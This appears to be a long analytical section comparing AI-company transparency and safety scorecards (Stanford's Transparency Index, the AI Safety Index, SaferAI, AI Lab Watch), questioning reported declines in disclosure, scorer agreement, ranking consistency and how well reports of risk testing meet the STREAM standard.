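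A company scoring 100% would presumably have done everything on Stein-Perlman's list, but it could still be unsafe. He has described the weights and scores as "largely judgment calls", but weighting all seven categories equally would leave the companies in the same order, with Anthropic at 26%, Google DeepMind at 20% and OpenAI at 15%. The judgements within each category are harder to test this way, and a different assessor could easily eliminate a gap as small as the one between OpenAI's 32% and Google DeepMind's 29% for risk assessment.

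## Has disclosure really declined since 2024?

A change of method lowered Anthropic's score on AI Lab Watch, and a similar problem affects the Transparency Index, the source of the best-known trend in AI transparency. The index's average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford University (2025) announced the result as a decline in transparency since 2024. But the index's team had changed which companies it scored, most of the questions and some of the ways it gathered evidence. Only about 6 points of the 17-point fall come from companies scored in both years, and the indicators on risk testing show no clear fall.

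### Companies that joined and left

Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and six of them were also in the first.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
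| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| **Average of the nine** | – | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** |

Wan and colleagues state many of these scores directly, and the others follow from the yearly changes reported in their paper and the 2024 edition. In one passage they give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but the table's figures of 46 and 31 must be correct, because the thirteen scores average 40.69 only with those figures.

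The 17.2-point fall in the average has three parts. Five companies from the 2024 edition were missing in 2025. They had averaged 62.6, so leaving them out lowers the 2024 average from 57.9 to 55.3. The average for the nine companies that stayed then fell to 49.2. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged only 21.5, which brought the overall 2025 average down to 40.7. The newcomers therefore account for 8.5 points of the fall, more than the 6.1 points from the nine that stayed.

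Low scores for developers new to the index don't show whether disclosure declined. DeepSeek may have been just as secretive in 2024, when nobody scored it. xAI is a clearer case, because the index's team asked it and eighteen other developers for reports in 2024 and left xAI out when it didn't supply one. The team scored xAI anyway in 2025 and gave it 14.

The 2024 average covers only developers that volunteered a report. If the team had also scored the five developers that sent no report that year, and had given each a 25 (the 2025 average for companies that didn't write their own reports), the 2024 average would have been about 49 instead of 58, and the later fall would have been half as large.

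Seven of the nine companies lost between 2 and 37 points, and two gained a lot, so the average depends heavily on which companies are included. Without IBM the average fall would be almost 11 points, and without Mistral it would be just over 2. It is safer to say that most companies scored lower in 2025 than to give a single figure for the industry.

### Stricter questions

A company could have published as much in 2025 as in 2024 and still lost points, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the team deliberately made several of the others harder.

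The questions about capabilities show how much changing the questions can affect scores. In 2024 a developer could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, even if the description was incomplete. Wan and colleagues thought it wasn't useful to learn that a language model could do "text generation", so they asked which specific capabilities the developer had trained for in the last phase. They also added a question on how far the training data overlaps with the test questions, which no company answered adequately. The average score for capabilities fell from 89% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. Developers advertise what their models can do, so they are unlikely to have become half as open about it in a year and a half.

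The scoring in 2024 was also lenient, by the team's own account. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) write that they usually rounded up when a disclosure seemed worth half a point, and read unclear passages in the company's favour. They add that a later edition might round down instead, and might raise the standard for indicators that most developers already met. Companies averaged 93% on the user interface in 2024, and the 2025 edition has no separate group of indicators for it.

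A few changes made points easier to get. A company now needs to disclose only its five largest data sources instead of all of them. It can also earn a point by explaining that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much electricity a training run used. These concessions probably don't offset the stricter rules, though nobody can tell from the published totals. To measure the effect, someone would have to score the 2025 disclosures against the 2024 indicators.

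### Who wrote the reports

Fourteen companies wrote reports on themselves for the 2024 edition, and seven did for 2025. The share of contacted developers that agreed to write one fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM, although the team contacted a different and larger group for 2025. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy.

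In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those whose reports the index team compiled averaged 25. A company can include unpublished facts in its own report, which the team can't find by searching. The difference is greatest for training data, computing power and other inputs. On 59% of those indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned the point. For indicators about the model itself, including its risks, the share was 17%.

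Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To check this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only with something already public, such as open weights or a change log. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5. All thirteen companies passed two of the six, the change log and the terms of use. On the other four, the averages were 2.6 and 1.5, a gap proportionally almost as large as the gap in total scores. Much of that gap may therefore exist because the companies that decline are more secretive in general, though four indicators are too few to settle it.

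Of the nine companies in both editions, only Anthropic and Mistral stopped writing their own reports. The other seven averaged 56.0 in 2024 and 54.1 in 2025. Five of those seven scored lower, but large gains by IBM and Writer nearly offset their losses. Mistral's assessed model also changed, from Mistral 7B, a small model with open weights, to Medium 3, a closed commercial one, and its points for inputs fell from 15 to 0.

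Wan and colleagues aren't sure whether Anthropic put in less effort than in 2024. It didn't write a report, but its staff discussed the draft scores at length with the index team. Such discussions raise scores a lot. In 2025, companies gained an average of 9.7 points between their draft and final scores, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The average draft score was therefore only about 31.

### How the index raised its own scores in 2024

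The 2024 edition is an unusually high starting point because asking companies for reports made them publish more. The 2023 edition used only information that was public by 15 September 2023, as Stanford CRFM explains. The next edition, six months later, kept the same indicators and standards but let companies supply new information. They did so on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Not all of this information was good enough to earn a point, but it added 14.2 points to the average score.

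Without those points, the 2024 average would have been about 44, a rise of about 7 points since 2023 instead of 21. AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha got roughly half of their points from new information. OpenAI added one fact, about its ability to detect text written by GPT-4, which raised its score by one point.

Much of the new information was useful. Six companies gave new details of how much computing power they had used, and AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2, the model being assessed. Some disclosures were easier to make, such as those by BigCode (a joint project of Hugging Face and ServiceNow), Microsoft and Mistral that they had paid no outside workers to produce training data. These statements satisfied several indicators on how a company treats such workers. The average on those indicators rose from 17% to 50%, but it would have been 36%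 without the companies that had no such workers.

The 2024 rise was real in that the public learned new facts. But those facts described particular models, so a company had to disclose equivalent ones for its next flagship. AI21 Labs first disclosed the carbon emissions from training Jurassic-2 in its 2024 report. In 2025, it gave no such figure for Jurassic-2's successor, Jamba, and instead pointed to its computing suppliers' sustainability programmes.

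Comparing 2025 with 2023 avoids the 2024 peak, although the questions still differ. The six companies scored in all three editions averaged 35.8 in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43.0 in 2025, a net gain of 7 points. All of that gain came from AI21 Labs and Amazon, which both started with very low scores. The other four, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged 44.5, 51.8 and 38.3, a net loss of about 6 points. From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic gained 10 points and Google gained 1, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta lost 23.

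### Facts that companies stopped publishing

The best evidence of a real decline is when a company withholds information about its new flagship model that it disclosed for its old one. Adding new indicators or new companies to an index can't produce such a change. Wan and colleagues give several examples.

| Company | For the 2024 flagship | For the 2025 flagship |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Training data of 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | No figure |
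| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure as the supplier of computing power | No supplier named |
| Meta | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips used for training | Type of chip and total hours, but not the number of chips |
| Meta | Categories of harmful content that the model should avoid | No equivalent list of permitted and prohibited behaviour |
| OpenAI | How reviewers and automated systems catch misuse, and when OpenAI warns, suspends or bans users | A line on refusing to generate images that may break its rules |
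| Mistral | Open weights | Closed weights |

Information about older models is still online, but how Meta restricted Llama 2 tells readers little about Llama 4. According to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's institute for research on AI and society (HAI), Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was late with its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. British lawmakers questioned Google's delay because the company had publicly promised to release such documents.

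Developers can sometimes disclose less without losing points. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported training its model on 768 Nvidia and 2,048 Google chips. A year later it reported "about 1,500 processors", roughly 60% of them from Nvidia. Wan and colleagues consider the later figures less precise, but AI21 lost no points for them.

Wan and colleagues connect the declines to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market. Companies' own explanations fit this. In its 2025 entries, Anthropic described the information as proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that exact computing figures, combined with other details, would let competitors work out its methods and might help attackers reverse-engineer the model. These arguments apply mainly to how companies build their models and are much weaker as reasons for not naming outside testers.

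The examples show that some companies withdrew some kinds of information, but not how common this was. Wan and colleagues looked for changes on the nine unchanged indicators, which compare the same company on the same question, but they give examples rather than a total score. Each indicator is worth one point, so these nine could account for only a small part of a 29-point fall such as Meta's.

### The indicators on red teaming

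Developers disclosed more about risks in 2024 than in 2023. The questions were identical in both years, and developers satisfied 1.6 more of the seven risk indicators on average, the third-largest gain of any group of indicators. The change to company-written reports may explain part of the gain, though Bommasani and colleagues don't list risks among the areas where new information was concentrated.

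Scores from after 2024 cannot be compared exactly with earlier ones. Stanford HAI publishes every company's score on every indicator, but the questions have changed. None of the five 2025 indicators on risks is the same as in 2024. The team merged the tests for accidental and deliberate harm, replaced the descriptions of risks with a complete list, and split outside evaluation into two indicators.

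The number of companies that passed can still put a limit on how much disclosure could have fallen. Bommasani and colleagues give totals for several of the 2024 risk indicators. The table lists these beside the nearest 2025 equivalents.

| What companies published | 2024, all 14 companies | 2025, all 13 companies | 2025, the nine in both editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the risks (2024) or a complete list (2025) | 12 | 9 | 8 |
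| Test results for unintended harm | 5 | 4, with both kinds of harm combined | 4, with both kinds of harm combined |
| Test results for deliberate misuse | 4 | 4, with both kinds of harm combined | 4, with both kinds of harm combined |

Only five companies passed on unintended harm in 2024, so at most five of the nine can have passed. Four of the nine passed the merged indicator in 2025, so the number passing fell by at most one and may have risen. On naming the risks, the number fell at most from nine to eight. These results rule out a large fall on either point for the established companies as a group, at least as the index measures them. One company could still have stopped passing while another started.

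The 2025 average for the whole Risks group, 32%, makes disclosure look worse than this because it includes the newcomers, which averaged 5%. The other nine companies averaged 44%, but that figure isn't comparable with the 2024 figures for risks, because the Risks group now also covers what used to be separate indicators on trustworthiness, where companies had averaged only 29%.

Outside testing offers even less to compare. The earlier editions asked whether outsiders had evaluated the model's risks. Two indicators replaced this question, and one of them also requires companies to disclose the terms of the work. Anthropic and OpenAI named many testers but did not earn the point because of this requirement. A lower pass rate under that rule would not mean that companies had become more secretive about their testers. The indicators for bug bounties, disclosure policies and legal protection for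 researchers belong to a group added in 2025, so they have no trend yet.

Average disclosure about safeguards stayed at 31% when one of the five indicators in the 2025 group is excluded. That indicator concerns protection against theft of the model, which has nothing to do with red teaming, and eight companies passed it. Including it raises the 2025 average to 37%.

OpenAI's 14-point fall is a poor measure of how much it discloses about red teaming. In 2025, OpenAI still scored well above average on risks and safeguards. Its total was low mostly because it earned at most 3 of the 34 points for data, computing power and other inputs.

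Some of IBM's 31-point gain may reflect skill at answering the index's questions as well as greater openness. The index team supplied example answers with the questions for the first time in 2025, and nearly all of IBM's entries follow their format. IBM's 2025 report gives numerical results for seven kinds of harm, from violence to leaks of personal information, where other companies might have referred readers to a technical report. But those results are labelled as Granite 3.0's, while the index lists Granite 3.3 as IBM's flagship.

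The missing Llama 4 report and the late Gemini 2.5 documents are the strongest signs of a decline that could affect disclosure of red teaming, because developers usually describe their tests in such documents. But each case concerns a single release, and Meta had changed its approach by 2026, when it named eight outside organisations that had worked on the tests of Muse Spark.

The other projects don't provide a more reliable trend. The Future of Life Institute gave six of eight companies lower grades for risk assessment in July 2026 than in December 2025, but some of its reviewers and most of the models had changed. It also graded seven companies in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), eight in the next edition and nine in 2026, so its overall averages have the same problem as the Transparency Index's. SaferAI's scores fell after 2024 partly because it stopped counting system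 cards, where developers publish most of what they say about red teaming.

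## Would other scorers give the same scores?

A score can also depend on who reads the documents. When a system card names five outside testers but leaves out the terms of their work, one scorer may accept that as disclosure and another may not. Of the four projects, only the Transparency Index reports how often its scorers agree. For the others, the best available check is whether they rank the same companies in the same order.

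### Two scorers, one report

Two members of the Transparency Index team score each company separately before they discuss their differences. They agreed on 85.2% of decisions in 2023, 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025, according to Wan and colleagues. In 2025 they disagreed on 138 of 1,300 decisions, an average of about 11 per company.

These rates are less impressive than they look, because most of the scores are zeros. Midjourney and xAI each got 14 points out of 100. Even if they had earned those points on entirely different indicators, they would still have matched on the other 72. They actually match on 88, and Alibaba and DeepSeek also match each other on 88. Two companies' scores can therefore match almost as often as two scorers' scores for the same company's report.

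Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It compares the scorers' actual agreement with what it would be if each awarded the same share of points but picked the indicators at random. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed.

Calculating it for 2025 takes an assumption, because Wan and colleagues don't give the share of points each scorer awarded. The average draft score, about 31 out of 100, is a reasonable guide. If both scorers awarded 31% of the points:

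- they would both award a point by chance on 0.31 × 0.31 = 9.6% of decisions;
- they would both withhold it by chance on 0.69 × 0.69 = 47.6%;
- chance agreement would be 57.2%;
- kappa would be (0.894 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572), or about 0.75.

The scorers thus achieved about three-quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance. The assumption matters little, because kappa would barely change even if one scorer had been the stricter in all 138 disagreements. Using the final averages instead gives kappas of about 0.68 for 2023, 0.70 for 2024 and 0.78 for 2025, so agreement probably did improve. The stricter wording and the example answers introduced in 2025 may have helped.

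Some disagreements cancel out in a company's total score. If the two scorers were equally likely to give the higher score in each disagreement, their totals for a company would typically differ by about three points. That could reverse the order of Google (41) and Amazon (39), but it would be very unlikely to put Anthropic (46) behind OpenAI (35).

The Risks percentage is much more sensitive to disagreement because it depends on only five indicators. If scorers agree on these as often as on the rest, and their disagreements are independent, they would disagree about at least one of the five for 43% of companies (1 − 0.894⁵ = 0.43). Agreement on the risk indicators may well be lower than the 89.4% for the whole index, because it takes more judgement to decide whether a developer has published results for most of its listed risks than whether it has a public change log. Wan and colleagues don't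 give a separate rate for the risk indicators, which readers would need to know how far to trust those scores.

The rate also comes from scorers on the team that designed the indicators, who may share an understanding of the rules that an outsider would lack. Outsiders can try scoring the reports, but Stanford HAI describes the team's scores as the only validated ones.

### A different search, a different score

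Both scorers read the same report, so their agreement doesn't show whether another search would have found the same evidence. For the six companies that didn't write reports, the index's human team and its AI agent searched separately, which gives some idea of this.

The agent found more than the humans on 8 to 17 indicators per company, and the humans found more on 4 to 16. On average, the two searches differed on 21 of the 100 indicators, about twice the number on which two scorers disagreed. For Alibaba, they differed on 32, with the agent finding more on 16 and the humans on the other 16. Language may have contributed, though a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searching for the two Chinese companies. Some of these differences would not change a score, because the extra material may still not be enough to earn the point.

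The agent did worst on data and computing power, where it found extra material on at most one indicator per company and missed material on up to eight. Wan and colleagues think this is because the answers are deep inside a few long documents. The agent did best on the period after release, where it found extra material on 3 to 14 indicators. Results were more even for indicators on the model itself, which include the risk tests. For red teaming, a second search is therefore most likely to change the results on bug bounties and policies towards outside researchers.

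The other projects also depend on searches, and there is little reason to expect the evidence gathered by the Future of Life Institute's staff, or by Stein-Perlman working alone, to have fewer gaps.

Companies' replies to their draft scores also made a large difference. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators (median 21). Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, or roughly one point for every two updates, although a few score changes came from the team applying its standards more consistently across companies.

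Most of this gain reflects better evidence rather than careless scoring. But a company has good reason to contest a 0 and none to contest a 1 it didn't deserve, so this stage corrects harsh mistakes better than generous ones. It also favours companies that take part. Of the six that didn't write reports, Wan and colleagues name only Anthropic and DeepSeek as having responded to their draft scores. AI21 Labs' 19-point gain was larger than the final gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek. Someone who scored only what companies had published beforehand would get lower totals and could easily rank the companies differently.

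### How much the other projects reveal about agreement

The Future of Life Institute does not report how often its reviewers agree or how widely their grades vary. A company would get a C+ if four reviewers each gave it a C+, or if they gave it an A, a B, a D+ and a D, because (4.0 + 3.0 + 1.3 + 1.0) / 4 is about 2.3, a C+.

The institute nevertheless publishes overall scores to two decimal places, which puts Z.ai (0.88) just ahead of Alibaba Cloud (0.87). If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given Z.ai a D- instead of a D, its overall score would have fallen to 0.87, the same as Alibaba Cloud's.

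The published comments show that reviewers sometimes disagreed. They had almost no evidence on how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were no reports of retaliation either. Reviewers also choose how much weight to give each indicator, which the institute acknowledges makes consistency harder. Two panels could agree on every fact about a company's tests and still give it different grades. The institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without identifying reviewers, which would show readers whether a gap of half a letter grade means much.

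SaferAI publishes far more of its reasoning but doesn't give an agreement rate in its account of the scoring. Stelling and colleagues write that the team reviewed and revised the first scores until "disagreements were minimal". The reviewers were checking existing scores, and people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two people who had scored separately.

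SaferAI's four dimensions are also hard to compare, because governance had a different first scorer from the other three. A company that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance is easier because companies can copy practices from other industries. They may be right, but a more generous governance scorer would produce the same pattern, and the reviewers checked for consistency between companies, not between dimensions.

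This problem doesn't affect comparisons of companies on open-ended red teaming, since the same researcher first scored all of them. But an agreement rate wouldn't be very informative there, because 20 of the 24 scores (two criteria for twelve companies) are 0% and the other four are 10%. Two scorers who each gave 10% to four items at random and 0% to the rest would agree 72% of the time.

Stelling and colleagues call their ratings replicable because they publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score. A reader can repeat the work but might not get the same scores. When SaferAI repeated its own ratings, OpenAI's score for classifying known risks roughly doubled for apparently the same framework, though revised criteria may explain some of the change.

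AI Lab Watch had only one scorer, so there is no agreement to measure.

### Errors in the published figures

Wan and colleagues give inconsistent scores for Anthropic (46 and 43) and Meta (31 and 28). The overall average supports the higher figures, and so do other numbers in the paper. Anthropic and OpenAI differ on 15 indicators. OpenAI alone has the point on two and Anthropic alone on the other 13, so Anthropic must be 11 points ahead of OpenAI's 35, at 46. The paper also states that the eight American companies other than IBM average 36.5, which is true only if Anthropic has 46 and Meta 31. With the lower figures, they would average 35.75. Readers can also check the totals by adding up each company's published indicator scores.

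Wan and colleagues also give two figures for Meta's fall since 2024, 29 points and 23. The correct one is 29, and 23 is the fall since 2023. They rank Meta eighth, but it should be ninth, behind DeepSeek. They don't state DeepSeek's score in the text, but it follows from their other figures. DeepSeek and Alibaba average 29 points and differ on 12 indicators, with DeepSeek earning the point on nine and Alibaba on three, so DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26.

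An error accounts for most of the gap that Wan and colleagues report between established technology firms, which averaged 46.4, and start-ups, which averaged 35.6. They list xAI among the established firms but leave it out of that group's average. If every company is counted in the group where they list it, established firms average 41.0 and start-ups 40.4.

None of these mistakes involves the risk indicators, but they are a reason to check a surprising number against the detailed scores before quoting it.

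The Future of Life Institute grades OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The C fits the institute's apparent practice of rounding down, since a C+ starts at 2.3. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the previous edition, so a drop of 0.03 was enough to lower its grade on the scorecard.

### Do the projects rank companies in the same order?

The table shows overall scores and ranks for the five companies that all four projects cover.

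| Company | Transparency Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, December 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 (1st) | 2.66 (1st) | 35% (1st) | 27% (1st) |
| OpenAI | 35 (3rd) | 2.28 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) | 17% (3rd) |
| Google | 41 (2nd) | 2.01 (3rd) | 20% (4th) | 21% (2nd) |
| Meta | 31 (4th) | 1.32 (4th) | 22% (3rd) | 5% (4th) |
| xAI | 14 (5th) | 0.65 (5th) | 17% (5th) | 3% (5th) |

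Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. It equals 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of companies and S is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks. Only OpenAI and Google rank differently in the Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index, by one place each. S is therefore 2, and with five companies the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

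The Transparency Index and AI Lab Watch rank developers in the same order, so their correlation is 1. The AI Safety Index has a correlation of 0.9 with both SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. SaferAI has a correlation of 0.7 with both the Transparency Index and AI Lab Watch.

These figures are high, but five companies are too few to show much. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those have a correlation of at least 0.9 with any given ranking, so a random ranking would match that closely one time in 24. The projects also agree mostly on first and last place, where all of them put Anthropic and xAI respectively. For the three companies in between, the Transparency Index has a correlation of 0.5 with the AI Safety Index and −0.5 with SaferAI.

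The correlation also depends on when the indices were published. The AI Safety Index's previous edition came out in the same month as the Transparency Index, and xAI was then slightly ahead of Meta. With that edition, the correlation is 0.8.

The scores agree less when the comparison includes companies that only two of the projects rate. Across the eight companies in both the Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index, the correlation is 0.79. The two indices differ most on DeepSeek, which ranks fourth of the eight for transparency and seventh for safety. DeepSeek earned many of its transparency points by describing its model and computing power, which don't count toward the AI Safety Index. Adding Amazon, which the Transparency Index and SaferAI both rate, lowers their correlation from 0.7 to 0.54.

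### Where the rankings differ

Overall scores include a lot besides red teaming. The next table shows the part of each project that comes closest to it.

| Company | Transparency Index: Risks | AI Safety Index: Risk Assessment | SaferAI: open-ended red teaming | AI Lab Watch: risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60% | C+ | 0% | 44% |
| OpenAI | 60% | C+ | 0% | 32% |
| Google | 20% | C+ | 0% | 29% |
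| Meta | 20% | D+ | 0% | 1% |
| xAI | 0% | D- | 0% | 1% |

SaferAI gives all five companies 0% on this item, so its scores can't be used to confirm or contradict anyone's ranking. The other three projects put Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top and xAI at the bottom. OpenAI is third overall on the Transparency Index, but not when only risks are counted.

The projects differ most on Google, which ranks second, third or fourth overall. Its risk tests contributed little to its second place for transparency, as it scored much higher on how it releases its models (88%) and on safeguards for products that use them (100%). It scored no higher than Meta on risks, yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it the same C+ as the two leaders.

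The scores probably differ in part because the projects used different evidence. The Transparency Index covered Gemini 2.5, and Google may have lost the point for risk results because it delayed publishing its documents. The institute's reviewers graded Gemini 3.1 Pro and had Google DeepMind's full answers about its outside testers.

SaferAI ranks Google low because of the wording of Google's framework. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta commits more explicitly to modelling risks and to monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The two companies are only two points apart, so a slightly different reading of a few passages could reverse their order.

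Stelling and colleagues argue that the assessments complement one another because each measures a different aspect of safety practice. That is a fair explanation of why they disagree, but if SaferAI and AI Lab Watch measure different things, both could rank Anthropic first without either confirming the other's score. Their agreement might still reflect something general about Anthropic, such as a larger safety staff or a habit of writing things down.

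None of the other projects rates IBM, which came first on the Transparency Index with a score of 95, or Writer and AI21 Labs, which came second and third. All five companies in the comparison scored 46 or less on that index, so nobody knows whether its top scorers would do well in the other projects' ratings.

Stanford's scorers gave IBM full marks for its disclosures, but a reviewer who wanted tests of dangerous capabilities could give the same disclosures a poor grade. The Future of Life Institute's staff look mainly for such tests, whereas IBM's published results cover harms such as violence and discrimination.

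### Agreement based on the same evidence

Agreement between two projects is weaker evidence if one of them relied on the other. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's sheet on safety frameworks included SaferAI's scores, so the institute's reviewers may have known those scores before they gave their own.

The institute's 2026 grades are the closest thing to an outside rescoring of SaferAI's work, because its reviewers graded frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and much of the same evidence. They gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. This order matches SaferAI's except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. Some frameworks had changed in the meantime. Google DeepMind's, for example, had added coverage of manipulation and misalignment, which might explain why it moved ahead of Meta.

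The two groups differ more over companies with no framework. SaferAI doesn't score them, while the institute's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, only one step below xAI, which has a framework. The reviewers gave both companies some credit for having safety teams and signing voluntary commitments.

The material from SaferAI isn't the reason the institute's overall ranking resembles SaferAI's. Frameworks are only one of the institute's six domains. Without that domain, OpenAI would still average at least 2.19 and Google DeepMind at most 2.02, assuming the institute rounds down, as it appears to. The other three companies would also keep their places.

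Both projects also draw on Stein-Perlman's site, AI Lab Watch. The institute uses the site's list of companies' safety research, and Stelling and colleagues rely on the site for the claim that xAI's Grok 4 exceeded hacking thresholds in an earlier draft of xAI's framework. Neither use involves copying a score, but a mistake on the site could spread to both projects.

Developers' own documents are a much larger shared source. Suppose a system card describes an outside test as extensive when the testers had only two days with the model. Scorers for the Transparency Index, the institute's reviewers and Stein-Perlman could all give the company credit based on that description. Their three favourable scores would then look like independent evidence, although they all relied on the same claim by the company.

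SaferAI is less exposed to this problem because it ignores system cards. That may be one reason its ranking matches those of the Transparency Index and AI Lab Watch less well, though five companies are too few to be sure.

The projects also share ideas about good practice. Wan and colleagues disclose that Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the Transparency Index, helped write the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Stelling and colleagues note that SaferAI's criteria resemble some of the code's provisions, and the Future of Life Institute shows its reviewers how the indicators relate to the code. A company that organises its documents around the code could therefore score higher in several projects. Companies that signed at least part of the code averaged 11.2 points more on the 2025 Transparency Index than those that didn't, but Wan and colleagues think the code came out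 too late to have caused the difference.

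## Does a high score mean that a model was well tested?

If every scorer gave a company the same high score, the company might still have tested its model badly. To conclude from a score that the testing was good, a reader has to assume four things:

- the developer's documents are accurate;
- the tests it published are a fair sample of the tests it ran;
- the indicators cover what makes a test good;
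- the scored model is the one people now use.

### True statements about some of the tests

None of the four projects can compare a system card with the developer's test records. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from other industries of what can go wrong when outsiders depend on a company's account. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests for its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. These cases are a reason not to take a system card's accuracy for granted, though they don't show that any AI developer has manipulated or obscured its results.

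A developer can also mislead readers without writing anything false. Suppose it runs twenty tests, gets alarming results on three and publishes only the other seventeen. A scorer who sees seventeen detailed, accurate results may well rate this developer above a competitor that ran ten tests and published all the results.

Milder forms of selection already occur. According to McCaslin and colleagues, some developers have reported results only for models with safeguards switched on. This makes a model look less dangerous than it will be once someone finds a way around the safeguards. On ordinary capability benchmarks, companies have tried several variants of a model to get a good score, or compared their model with competitors' outdated scores. McCaslin and colleagues think similar problems might arise with safety tests. Developers also often prepare these reports on tight commercial schedules,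 which can leave gaps.

A company can also score too low if it does the work but doesn't disclose it. Wang and colleagues (2025) examined whether 16 companies had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. Wan and colleagues report that the commitment to protect model weights had the least public evidence. Eleven of the 16 companies had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 Transparency Index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their protections against theft, partly because the index prompted some of them. The two groups of companies differ, but some of those eight were probably protecting their weights before they disclosed it.

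The White House commitments also covered tests for dangerous capabilities, and the same problem applies to them. A company can raise its score by doing more red teaming or by describing red teaming it has already done, and a scorer who sees only the documents may not be able to tell which it did.

### What STREAM requires of a report

A more detailed way to judge a report is to check it item by item. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports") to do this, and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The current version has 28 criteria in six groups and covers benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

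| Group | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which threat the test relates to; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and scoring | How many questions there are and of what type; who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model; which safeguards were on; what prompts and tools the model had |
| Performance | Average or best results; the margin of uncertainty; the number of runs |
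| Comparison | How human experts did on the test, and who they were |
| Interpretation | What result would have changed the conclusion; how long staff had to interpret the results before release; any notable disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, so fewer than 28 apply to most tests. For example, the report should describe the graders if people graded the answers, or the grading model if another AI model did. A report partly satisfies a criterion if it contains every element on a minimum list. To satisfy the criterion fully, it also needs most or all of the elements on a longer list.

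Developers can leave out dangerous details if they show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. The statement also gives readers some assurance that the report is accurate, which none of the four scoring projects can provide.

McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM assesses the reporting, not the quality of the tests or conclusions. A developer could meet every criterion with a full description of a poor test. But readers could then see that the test was poor, which they couldn't do if the developer reported only a percentage.

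STREAM doesn't cover red teaming, though many of its criteria would carry over. The invented system card with eleven outside specialists gives the time they had and whether the safety filters were on. By STREAM's standards, it should also identify the exact version they attacked, describe their expertise and state what finding would have delayed the release. If any specialist thought the model was still unsafe, the card should mention that too. No indicator in the Transparency Index covers such disagreements.

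### Three reports checked against STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM did. Reed and his co-authors had all helped write the standard. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed at the time, so reports from the rest of the industry would probably have done worse.

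For most of the tests, two of the three authors separately judged each applicable criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then settled disagreements by discussion or, in a few cases, by majority vote. Only one author initially assessed the Gemini report, because time was short. The companies' safety teams could object before the results were final.

OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a set of open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The highest result for any test in Anthropic's report was 11 of 23, and in Google DeepMind's it was 5 of 19.

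All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. Stein-Perlman had made this last complaint about AI companies' reports a few months earlier, using examples he called cherry-picked. Reed and colleagues checked every chemical and biological benchmark in the three reports, so the complaint is now harder to dismiss.

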